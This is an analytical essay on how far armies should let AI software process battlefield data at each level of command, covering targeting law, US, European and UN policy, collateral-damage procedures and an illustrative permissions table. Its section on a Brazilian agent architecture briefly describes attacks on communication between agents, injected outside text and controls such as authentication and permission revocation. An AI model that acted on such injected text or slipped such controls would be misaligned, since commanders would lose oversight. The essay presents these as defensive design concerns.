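In the scenario for allies, each country's system has its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority, and a coalition program combines their summaries. When another country joins, the list of systems that testers approved goes out of date. The allies will agree more closely about what is happening, but it will be harder to check whether they are right. If a Polish agent's inference appears on the coalition map and a German agent repeats it, Germany may seem to confirm a report that it only received. It will also be less clear which government is responsible for a mistake.

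### Evidence that expires

Richard and colleagues propose that test evidence should expire under stated conditions and that a named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Permission to use the system then depends on fresh evidence, which makes the decision to field it "a continuing act". A new agent joining the network or a measured change in behaviour could reopen the approval.

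To detect such a change, a force could keep a frozen copy of the system as tested and periodically give it the same inputs as the one in service. If their answers differ by more than the normal variation, the old test results no longer apply to the system in use. The force would have to pay for the extra computing, and nobody yet knows how large a difference should trigger a new test. The Pentagon's 30-day target makes this harder, because if a new model arrives every month, testers may not finish collecting evidence about one model before it is replaced.

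US Army Cyber Command is giving its agents more freedom in small steps. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that people check the agents' work daily, retrain them where necessary and decide which tasks they could do alone. For now, a human stays in the loop for every task. This process produces the kind of evidence from operational use that Richard and colleagues want. But retraining changes the agent that people had come to trust, so they should be able to reduce its permissions as well as extend them.

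The paper's largest omission is human supervision. Assessing it requires experiments on people, which the 240 practices didn't supply, and a measure of how well the agent performs, without which nobody can say whether an operator trusts it too much. Until criteria for assessing supervision exist, Richard and colleagues write, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present rather than on evidence that she oversees the agent. The rest of the analysis is also mostly reasoning from how agents and tests work. The researchers tested no military system, many of the remedies come from preprints, and classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

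### How to keep the doubt attached

A force could preserve doubt by sending provenance and a confidence level with each item, letting the next level see the raw data, and having that level use a different method. The table gives rough, invented figures for what these measures would require when a brigade sends its division 1,000 items a day. The figures assume video at 2 megabits per second, a good link with the same capacity, and a weak radio that carries 16 kilobits per second.

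| What the brigade adds | Data per day | Good link | Weak radio | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Provenance**, 500 bytes an item | 0.5 MB | 2 seconds | 4 minutes | Little, if software writes it |
| **Confidence**, 10 bytes an item | 0.01 MB | Under a second | 5 seconds | Half an hour, at 2 seconds an item |
| **Raw data**: a 10-second clip with every item | 2,500 MB | Nearly 3 hours | Two weeks | Nearly 3 hours to watch |
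| **Raw data**: clips for 20 items on request | 50 MB | 3 minutes | 7 hours | An hour, at 3 minutes an item |
| **A different method** at division, applied to every clip | 2,500 MB | Nearly 3 hours | Two weeks | Nearly 5 hours to settle disagreements |

Recording provenance seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. A record showing that both versions of the sighting came from one drone at 02:10 would have prevented the double counting. It would also let software find every summary that needs correcting once the company discovers the crane. Software has to write this record when it creates each item, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Richard and colleagues report that developers rarely build this in.

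Sending a confidence estimate takes almost no bandwidth, but each level has to recalculate it instead of copying it. The division is right about a crossing only if the vehicle is a bridge-layer, it works, and the enemy intends to use it there. If each of these is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only 51 percent. Staff also have limited attention for such numbers. David Jedynak of the defence supplier Curtiss-Wright told Osborn that systems must limit information to a rate people can take in, so it may be better to show a warning only on items that a decision depends on.

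The US Army says it is already opening up its raw data. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division describes a data layer that all echelons can use, which gives the commander "the rawest, most up-to-date data". Access to raw data helps only if someone looks at it. A division could check the 20 most important items each day and leave the rest. Sending one video clip over a weak radio link would take about 21 minutes, so the division might ask for a 100-kilobyte still image instead, which takes 50 seconds. The company also has to keep the video long enough for someone to request it.

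Using a different method takes the most resources because it has to start from the raw data. A second model that processes only the brigade's summary will miss whatever the summary left out. If the two methods each misclassify 5 percent of items independently, they will disagree on about 95 of the 1,000, and someone has to settle each case. The force could save bandwidth by running the second model at the battalion, where the video already is, and sending up only the result.

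It could also save the most demanding check for decisions that justify it. Before the corps moves its reserve south, an officer could trace the expected crossing back to one four-second clip and send another drone with a different sensor. If that takes 20 minutes, a corps with hours to decide can wait.

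## What do law and policy already settle?

The law of armed conflict and national policies apply to automatic processing, but they only partly settle which data may be processed this way and to what level of command. The law limits what a force may attack and requires it to verify targets before attacking. It doesn't list the kinds of data that software may process, and it assigns duties more by what people do than by their rank. National policies require named senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, but set few limits on software used to advise a headquarters.

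### Checking a target before an attack

The rules on how to fight are mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and in customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes this law, says in its casebook that customary law covers civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States never ratified the protocol, but customary law also requires precautions before an attack. Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack* cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law for this duty.

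The precautions are in Article 57 of the protocol, which Queguiner quotes in the ICRC's journal. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. The duty therefore falls on planners of any rank as well as on the officer who approves the strike. A captain who plans a strike around coordinates from a machine's list has to verify them too.

Which checks are feasible depends on the time and tools available, so automatic processing may make the duty to verify targets more demanding. If a launcher at a building is about to fire, an army might lawfully attack without recent images that would take a day to find. It would struggle to explain why nobody looked if its software could find them in ten seconds. The school in Minab had a website and a play area visible on public maps, so a check was probably feasible. Whether anyone broke the law depends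 partly on facts in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

A presentation to a conference of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) divides Article 57 into seven components, starting with "constant care" to spare civilians. That duty applies to military operations in general, not only to attacks, so it arguably covers maintaining a target database years before anyone proposes a strike.

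The law doesn't supply a number that a force could enter in its software. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject the common idea that an attacker must reach one fixed threshold of certainty, arguing that it neither matches how forces choose targets nor puts into practice the balance the law is meant to strike. For example, a software score of 0.83 for "rocket launcher" might be enough to attack a vehicle that is in an empty field and seems about to fire, but not one parked beside a clinic. A single detection threshold for the whole army can't account for this difference.

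Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to verify a target. On one view, Article 57 requires a certain analysis, which software may one day do as well as people or better. On the other, the duty belongs to the people who plan and decide, so they can't delegate it to software. The disagreement matters even when an officer makes the final decision. If she relies on software to verify the target, she may have met her duty on the first view, provided the software is good enough, but not on the second, because she hasn't verified anything herself.

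### Does planning software need a weapons review?

Article 36 requires states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. A new missile plainly needs such a review, but it is less clear whether a program that ranks targets for the missile does.

The argument against reviewing the program is that it injures nobody, that headquarters have always used maps and lists, and that lawyers can't examine every spreadsheet. Those in favor of a review point out that the program helps determine which building the missile hits. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes a similar case about American regulation. It recommends that the government treat the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

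How a program's output is used seems a better guide to whether it needs a weapons review than the type of software. A program that schedules fuel deliveries wouldn't need one, while one that proposes what to attack would. Software that counts lorries for a map becomes part of targeting when somebody connects the map to a target list, so the force would then have to reconsider whether it needs a review.

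A review under Article 36 could lead to restrictions on both the data a system processes and the levels of command that use it, though the article itself restricts neither. A lawyer can't assess a target-ranking program without knowing what data it uses. She might approve it for sightings of tanks but not for phone records that supposedly identify fighters, or approve it only for headquarters with a legal adviser. She would also need to reconsider her approval when the software changed, which could be every month if the Pentagon meets its target of fielding new commercial models within 30 days.

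### What commanders answer for

Articles 86 and 87 require commanders to prevent and act against violations by the people under them. A superior may be responsible for failing to act if he knew of a violation or had information that should have alerted him. These duties apply from the company to the top of the chain of command, so they don't set a level at which automatic processing has to stop.

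Software isn't a subordinate in this sense. A general answers for how his officers use it, and the system's records may affect what he should have known. Suppose a log shows that a brigade approved 1,000 targets without opening a single image. If that log is on the division commander's dashboard, he will find it hard to claim he had no warning. Sending more data up the chain of command could therefore increase senior officers' responsibility, even if they never read most of it.

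Commanders' responsibility leaves a gap, however. If an officer makes an honest, careful mistake because a database is wrong, and civilians die, there may be no violation for a superior to prevent or punish.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has a much more detailed policy for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

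The directive also requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons. Two of the Pentagon's under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and they or their counterparts must approve it again before it enters service. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires new approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

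Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior approval. Supervised autonomous weapons don't need it either if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects, not people. This second exemption covers rocket defence, where speed matters most.

The directive also requires data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit. Before most autonomous weapons enter service, officials must confirm that somebody will monitor changes in the data the weapons receive. These requirements are useful, but they apply equally to all data and don't identify any kind as unsuitable.

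The main gap is that the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator and ranks those selected. The directive therefore applies if a rocket launcher's own computer suggests targets to the crew, but it may not apply if a program at headquarters sends the crew the same suggestions by radio. Whether the data must be auditable could then depend on which computer runs the software, even though the risk to the people targeted is the same.

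### Looser rules for everything else

The Pentagon has principles for AI outside weapons. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed how projects follow them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the document is "a memo" and "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

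The GAO surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the more than 300 AI projects the Pentagon is building. The ten included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but it is worrying that three officials didn't know something so basic.

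The office that helps teach the tenets is also short of staff. In 2023 it received permission to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had hired three. The GAO recommended addressing the shortage but also said the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies. Meanwhile, in its January 2026 strategy memo, the department calls for an "AI-first" force.

The Pentagon has written precise rules about data in AI-assisted software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers may put non-public information into a generative AI tool only if the tool runs on the department's systems and department staff have approval to use it. They must record which models and significant datasets they used, and treat code from an AI as unverified. A person must approve any AI change to a function that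 affects safety or security.

These rules cover writing software, and the Pentagon has no comparable public rule for the maps and target lists that the finished software produces. A similar rule could require staff to treat a machine's report of a howitzer as unverified, record its source and have a person approve it before anyone acts on it. Following it would slow work down more on a battlefield than in a software office, so it would need exceptions.

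### The presidential memo of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase comes closer to the question of levels than anything else in these American texts, but it doesn't explain what software must do to respect a chain of command.

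The memo's promise of accountability covers a narrow set of obligations. Small Wars Journal reports that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for obligations about censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* similarly links their accountability to Americans' privacy and civil liberties. A commander whose staff struck a school because of an old database entry would have to be held accountable under other rules.

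Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks. In a letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, and his question covered both weapons and systems that recommend targets. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident so that allies would withdraw permission to use their bases or airspace. NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the update was due by early September. No revised directive seems to have appeared publicly by early December.

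These definitions mattered in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use its AI in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Hegseth insisted on any use that the department considered lawful, AP reports. During the war with Iran, Anthropic's Claude model reportedly helped staff rank targets for people to approve. Neither side's position would clearly have ruled this out, because such work doesn't make a weapon fully autonomous and no law plainly forbids it.

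### Germany and France

Under the ethical principles in the German defence ministry's AI strategy, people should continue to take "the important decisions" and AI systems should support them (Bundeswehr, 2026). This is close to General Freuding's position and has the same weakness, which is that somebody still has to determine which decisions are important. Committing a corps reserve obviously qualifies, but setting a detection threshold may not seem important to anyone, even though it affects the decision to commit the reserve.

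In January 2025 Bertrand Rondepierre, who heads the French defence ministry's AI agency, described three classes of use for military AI to members of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). "Organic" AI does office work that any large organisation needs. AI in "considered time" helps staff run operations, including intelligence and logistics. Embedded AI works in real time inside missiles, aircraft and other critical systems.

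This scheme takes account of the time available, but its middle class is so broad that it includes both a fuel forecast and an estimate of enemy intentions, although the forecast is much easier to check. Rondepierre added that nobody in the ministry would accept a tool that commanders didn't control, and that his agency works with the ministry's ethics committee but doesn't set the ethics itself. Jean-Michel Jacques, who chairs the National Assembly's defence committee and presided over the hearing, expected many officials to cite their personal criminal liability as a reason not to take risks with AI, and thought this was often an excuse for inaction. Some of that caution may be useful, however, if it leads an officer to ask what a system has been tested on.

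| Policy | Covers decision support? | Names a responsible rank or office? | Sets requirements for data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Directive 3000.09** | Only as part of a weapon | Yes, for most autonomous weapons | Yes: auditable sources and, for most autonomous weapons, monitoring of inputs |
| **US software instruction (September 2026)** | No, only software development | Developers remain accountable | Yes: limits on non-public data and a record of datasets |
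| **US Senate draft (June 2026)** | Probably, as military AI | "Commanders and operators", without a rank | Yes: records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| **German principle on important decisions** | Yes | No | No |
| **French classes of use** | Yes | No | No |

### European law and civilians' data

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to its risks, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, such as the Bundeswehr's battlefield software. A translation program sold to both armies and hospitals would still have to comply in its civilian use, so an army may get some benefit from the Act when it buys ordinary commercial software.

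The EU's data-protection regulation also doesn't cover activities outside the scope of EU law, including national security. Each member state decides in its own law how strictly its armed forces must handle personal data, within the limits of human rights law. The regulation still applies to civilian companies, so it restricts what personal data they can give armed forces, but not how military software then processes it. For example, a Lithuanian phone operator would need a legal basis to give a German brigade its customers' locations.

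The NSPM-11 safeguards that AP quotes concern the civil liberties and privacy of American citizens. They wouldn't protect an Iranian family whose phone records helped put their house on a target list.

### Talks at the United Nations

Governments at the UN have spent more time on autonomous weapons than on software for headquarters. That began to change on 24 December 2024, when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general. Morocco's *Application de l'Intelligence Artificielle dans le Domaine Militaire*, a 2025 submission to the UN, discusses intelligence, logistics and decision support, and deliberately leaves out autonomous weapons.

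Morocco wants AI to support commanders without replacing them, both when an officer has seconds to react and when a general staff is working on strategy. In one example from its submission, an officer reconsiders his instinct to stay after software estimates that a temporary retreat has a 90 percent chance of keeping his unit intact. Morocco presents this as a check on panic and bias, but it would be one only if the estimate were based on enough similar cases. Otherwise, the officer might give up a good position because of a guess.

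Another of Morocco's examples is a good argument against banning software from using civilians' data altogether. In it, software uses mobile phone data before a night raid on a village to warn that many civilians are probably there, and suggests changing the time. A force could allow software to count phones for this purpose but forbid it to identify their owners or score them as likely fighters.

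The UN is unlikely to settle soon what counts as enough human control. Countries in international talks haven't agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The votes on AI in nuclear command also showed that governments can endorse human control and still oppose a text about it. The ban on autonomous weapons that some campaigners want would not cover most decision-support software, because a person still approves its proposals.

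### How much judgment is appropriate?

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to American policy for years, and its supporters value its flexibility. A fixed rule, such as five minutes of review for every target, would take too long for a ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile and allow too little time for a staff with two weeks to plan a strike. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements and doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

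Some supporters also worry about rivals. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want to remove people from the decision to strike, for example with weapons that fire when a sensor detects movement. This may be a reason to build faster defences, but it doesn't show that an American staff can safely reduce its checks on targets.

Critics reply that nobody can tell when a commander has broken the rule. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the term has lacked a clear definition. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, so outsiders can't work out the term's meaning from past cases either. If an officer approves a target after looking at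 it for 80 seconds, two lawyers could disagree about whether that was appropriate, and the directive wouldn't settle the question.

The directive requires designers to make human judgment possible, and it requires the weapon's users to be trained and to take "appropriate care". A system could still meet the design standard if its users approved everything without looking. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June 2026 would go further by requiring the department to "ensure personnel exercise" that judgment.

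The bill would also make parts of the standard easier to check. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets, and the department would collect reports of failures and near misses. These requirements don't fix how long a review takes, so commanders would keep much of the flexibility they want. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The independent testing promised in the bill may also be hard to carry out, because the Pentagon has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

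Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, suggested a different standard. AP reports that he can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but said people must have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend". This standard concerns results, so a force could in principle measure it by counting unintended strikes in trials. It would also permit software that works well without human judgment. Supporters of the current phrase would object even if the software made fewer mistakes than people, because they want a person to have weighed the decision to kill.

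Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the definitions in the Pentagon's directive instead of replacing them. That seems sensible, since some parts of the directive are already precise. For example, an operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but not "any tank of this model." A definition of appropriate judgment could use similar examples.

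Congress may yet pass its own rules on human judgment. The annual defence bill had not passed as of 17 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and Democrats were preparing to take control of both chambers. Democratic senators wrote most of the bill's language on human judgment, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so it could survive the change of control.

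## How could a force write the rule?

Since neither the law nor national policy settles the question, a force has to write the rule itself. The closest published model appears to come from Brazil. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests what AI agents might read and do for the country's navy, army and air force.

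### The Brazilian proposal

In this design, an officer's request goes to a coordinating program, which divides it among specialised agents. Each agent can reach only the data and tools for its own job. What the agents may do depends on the type of work:

| Type of use | Data within reach | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| **Administrative** | Non-sensitive records, such as logistics, finance and maintenance | Search and combine records fairly freely, and write reports |
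| **Strategic** | Consolidated intelligence and higher-level plans | Write analyses and scenarios, while generals and the ministry decide |
| **Operational** | Command data for a whole theatre | Connect information and propose courses of action, which the commander must approve |
| **Tactical** | Sensor data from one unit or platform, possibly live | Give immediate alerts and suggestions, while people control anything that affects weapons |

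Braga and colleagues would never let agents attack anything on their own. They also want every instruction to come from an authenticated source in the chain of command and to be logged for later audit. The system should check that each agent is still doing its authorised task, and it should prevent text from outside sources from changing the agent's behaviour. Agents must verify each other's identity before they exchange information. The paper cites tests in which attacks on communication between agents succeeded up to 100 percent of the time without adequate safeguards.

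Nobody has built the system, and Braga and colleagues call their proposal conceptual. They suggest trying a prototype in a simulated exercise and measuring the time it saves, the quality of its recommendations, the share of recommendations that come with complete evidence, its resistance to attack, and the cost of human oversight. To measure quality, they would compare the agent's recommendations with experts' answers. If experts list five good courses of action and the agent proposes four, three of which are on the list, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent.

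The measure of oversight combines how long people take to approve a recommendation with how often they override one. As with target approvals, a low override rate is hard to interpret unless the exercise includes planted errors.

The four types of use are also an awkward basis for a rule because administration isn't a level of command. Both companies and ministries do it. A ministry official who adds up the army's fuel is doing administrative work at the strategic level, and the proposal doesn't settle which limits apply to him.

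A bigger problem is that access depends mainly on the work and hardly at all on how reliable the data are. At the operational level, an agent may combine a brigade's report of its own position with a guess about the enemy's. Evidence attached to the recommendation would help an officer find the guess, but only after the agent had used it. The proposal seems too strict for routine supply, because even administrative agents may only write reports and couldn't send out a fuel truck.

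### Three American categories

The Department of War sorts its leading AI projects into enterprise, intelligence and warfighting, according to GovCIO Media's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told reporters that enterprise use makes office work more efficient, as in any large organisation. Intelligence use includes analysing satellite data, and warfighting use includes logistics planning.

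The same fuel records could therefore count as administrative in Brazil and as warfighting in the United States. Siegel reports that Michael, in the United States, calls warfighting the most important of the three. Both classifications make sense, because a fuel return is an administrative record until someone uses it to decide which battalion can advance.

The American categories group projects but don't limit them. One enterprise project, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff at every classification level, so readers can tell little about a project's data from the label "enterprise". The department's January memo also makes it harder to withhold data. The department's chief AI office can order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses has seven days to justify the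 refusal to an under secretary. A force with this policy would need someone willing to defend each restriction in its rule about data.

### Approval by expected harm

An older American practice is more useful here. American forces have often decided who may approve a strike by estimating how many civilians it would kill. Defense Daily describes the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number set in advance for a type of target or an area. If a strike was likely to kill more civilians than the cut-off, the officer in charge had to ask a higher commander for approval, and in some cases the defence secretary or the president. The cut-off was typically zero for a low-level enemy commander and 30 for Osama bin Laden, according to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air war against Islamic State.

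The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how analysts made the estimate. They drew the area the weapon could affect and looked for civilian objects inside it. If there were none, the risk was low and they could stop. Otherwise they moved to a more detailed analysis and considered, for example, a different weapon or a fuse that detonates the weapon underground. They estimated casualties only at the fifth and last level. A target above the cut-off became "sensitive" and went to a special review.

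A target near a border also became sensitive if the staff couldn't keep the weapon's effects on one side of the border, even if they expected no casualties. A rule like this would cover a company about to fire across a border.

Commanders could limit the permission to a specific place and time. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that the Pentagon let Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the war, approve strikes that might kill civilians. Previously, Central Command had to approve higher-risk strikes. Some areas had a limit of ten civilian deaths. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last only hours. The riskiest strikes still needed White House approval.

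The Pentagon dropped the cut-off values in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that they had been neither effective nor useful. Gersten's account gives this some support. He recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a higher limit, and said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If Austin always agreed, the calls added delay but perhaps little control, although having to make them may have discouraged weak requests.

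A more serious weakness is that the procedure depends on the estimate, so a rule that sends dangerous cases to a higher level of command can't help when nobody recognises the danger. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there.

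This weakness matters more when software estimates the harm, because its estimate then determines whether a senior officer sees the case. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon already uses a partly automated tool for these estimates and considers it impractical to measure how much the tool reduces civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagrees and says that predicted and actual damage differ. A force should at least give people grounds other than the software's estimate for sending a case upward.

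### An illustrative table

A force could combine the two approaches by setting a limit for each type of data at each level of command, then adding conditions based on possible harm. To set the limits, it could adapt *HAIF* (2026), a framework for civilian teams that work with AI. The framework rates how well defined a task is, how easily people can check the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done that task before. These ratings determine which of four tiers of autonomy applies. A well-defined and easily checked task that the AI has mastered gets the highest tier if errors would be minor, but only the second if they would be serious. An AI that is new to a task starts with a pilot at most, however capable it is in general.

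*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) adds the question of whether anyone can undo the action. A programmer can reverse a change to code, but an operator may not be able to reverse a command to a chemical plant. In an army, a commander can order a fuel truck to turn back but can't recall a shell after it has been fired.

The table below is an example based on these criteria and the data criteria from earlier sections. No force has adopted it. Each column is a level of command that uses the output, and each cell names the last stage of processing that software may complete before a person must check the result. After that check, software may help with the next stage. "None" means that software may not even collect or forward the data by itself.

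| | Company | Brigade | Corps | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuel records** | Carry out | Carry out | Recommend | Recommend |
| **Drone video** | Interpret | Interpret | Gather | None |
| **Intercepted speech** | Interpret | Gather | Gather | Gather |
| **Civilians' phone data** | None | Interpret, counts only | Interpret, counts only | None |
| **A commander's intent** | Gather | Gather | Gather | Gather |

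The limits don't simply get stricter towards the top or the bottom. Four cells show why.

At brigade level, software may use fuel records to send out routine deliveries without human approval. If it arranges 60 a day and gets 5 percent wrong, three trucks make a wasted trip, and the units concerned will complain within hours. Checking every delivery for five minutes to prevent those three trips would take five hours of staff time a day. The permission should cover only routine cases, so the software would need approval before using a road that nobody had cleared or leaving a battalion with less than two days' fuel. At corps level, it may only make recommendations, because moving a division's reserve fuel can commit the corps to a plan.

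The limit on processing drone video automatically is stricter at corps level than at company level, because acting on a false detection does far more harm at a corps. Somebody should therefore check each detection before it appears on the corps map, and could do so at the battalion, where the video already is. Checking 400 new symbols a day at three minutes each would take 20 hours, or about one shift each for three people. A force that couldn't spare them could show unchecked symbols in a different colour and forbid the corps to commit its reserve because of them.

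A brigade may use software to count civilians' phones before a raid, as in Morocco's example, but not to identify their owners. A count could be better than historical census figures, which Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, told Defense Daily his colleagues had used for Iraq. He said he had since helped a university develop tools that could use combined phone data. But a count should only make the brigade more careful. Finding two hundred phones is a good reason to delay a raid, but finding none doesn't show that the village is empty, because the network may be down. The company gets the warning without the data, and the ministry gets nothing because it has no raid to plan.

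A commander's intent is the hardest data to process automatically, even though the text is short and reliable. At company level, software may deliver the order and confirm that it arrived complete. The company commander should work out what "delay the enemy east of the river" requires before he sees a program's interpretation, because there is no record to check that interpretation against. He could then use the program to look for tasks he had missed. The same limit applies at every level of command, because the interpretation is no easier to verify at a higher rank.

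### Three tests

If a brigade loses contact with its corps for twelve hours, most of the table still applies, because it requires a check by a person and not by a particular headquarters. The software is not allowed to do more on its own when the link fails. Similarly, according to Siegel's summary, the American directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to stay within its commander's intentions or pause for human input.

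Decisions that the brigade would normally send to the corps are harder to handle. The instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff offers a precedent in its "field" estimate of civilian harm, which a forward observer or an aircrew typically gives by voice when time is short. The instruction calls this a degraded method that may increase risk. Commanders have to authorise it and should make sure a certified analyst is somewhere in the approval chain. A force could likewise list in advance which decisions pass to the brigade commander when the link fails, and for how long. Automatic fuel deliveries need a time limit too. After a day without reports from the corps depots, the stock figures are partly guesses, and the software should go back to only recommending deliveries.

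Suppose the enemy sets up 30 inflatable rocket launchers overnight and the software reports them all as real. The companies lose some time under cover. At the brigade, an officer has to examine each launcher before anyone proposes a strike, but a good decoy may fool her too. According to the Joint Chiefs' instruction, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets, and staff must identify a target when they develop it and again before the attack. The table includes only one check, so strikes need an additional rule, preferably one that requires a different sensor.

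The force could also tighten a limit when a count is unusually high or low. If a brigade normally sees five launchers a night, a report of 30 could reduce the permission for launchers from "interpret" to "gather" until somebody has investigated. The enemy might then plant decoys to keep the staff busy, so the tighter limit should cover only launchers in that area and not the rest of the drone video.

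In the last test, an ally shares intercepted speech on condition that a linguist checks every translation before use. The table allows a company to receive a rough machine translation because a false warning of mortar fire does little harm. The ally's condition is stricter, so it should prevail. Software can easily apply the stricter condition because the stages are ordered, with "gather" before "interpret".

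Other conditions don't fit in the table. An ally might forbid the use of its data for strikes or require deletion after 30 days. The force has to attach those terms to the data as a label that stays with it, and they would also apply to any summary that combines the ally's intercepts with the force's own.

### What the rule needs besides the table

Each row needs an owner. The 2015 American instruction made the regional commander the authority for the no-strike list and required him to appoint one coordinator. It also made the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for data on protected sites, including educational ones. Even so, it was unclear who was responsible for the target entry on the school in Minab. It would be better for the software to show one officer's name and a deadline for answering objections.

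The rule also needs a list of conditions that send a case to a higher commander. The list should include expected civilian deaths, effects across a border, and serious disagreements between sources. An analyst's doubt should be enough by itself, because a person may notice something that the software has no category for.

Some permissions should expire sooner than others. The Joint Chiefs' instruction calls estimates of civilian harm "perishable". Permission to count phones might last for one raid, while permission to deliver fuel could last for months, as long as nobody changes the model.

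Logs should record which limit applied, who changed it, which software version was running and what the reviewer saw. Somebody then has to compare the logs with what happened. Garlasco complained that American forces never checked the number of deaths they had expected against the actual number. Without that comparison, a force can't tell whether its limits are too loose or too strict.

Finally, any user should be able to suspend a permission, but only its owner should be able to restore it. A written table won't restrain a program whose login allows more than the table does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving an agent access only to what its current subtask requires, and cancelling that access automatically, along the whole chain of agents, if the system detects suspicious behaviour. In wartime, automatic cancellation could leave 60 fuel deliveries with nobody to arrange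 them, so soldiers would have to keep practising the job by hand.

### Is a fixed table too slow for war?

The main objection comes from the Department of War's January memo, which states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine says the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

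Asking a higher headquarters can mean missing an opportunity. Gersten told Defense Daily that on 7 October 2001 an American drone found Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. A lawyer at Central Command in Florida stopped the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him.

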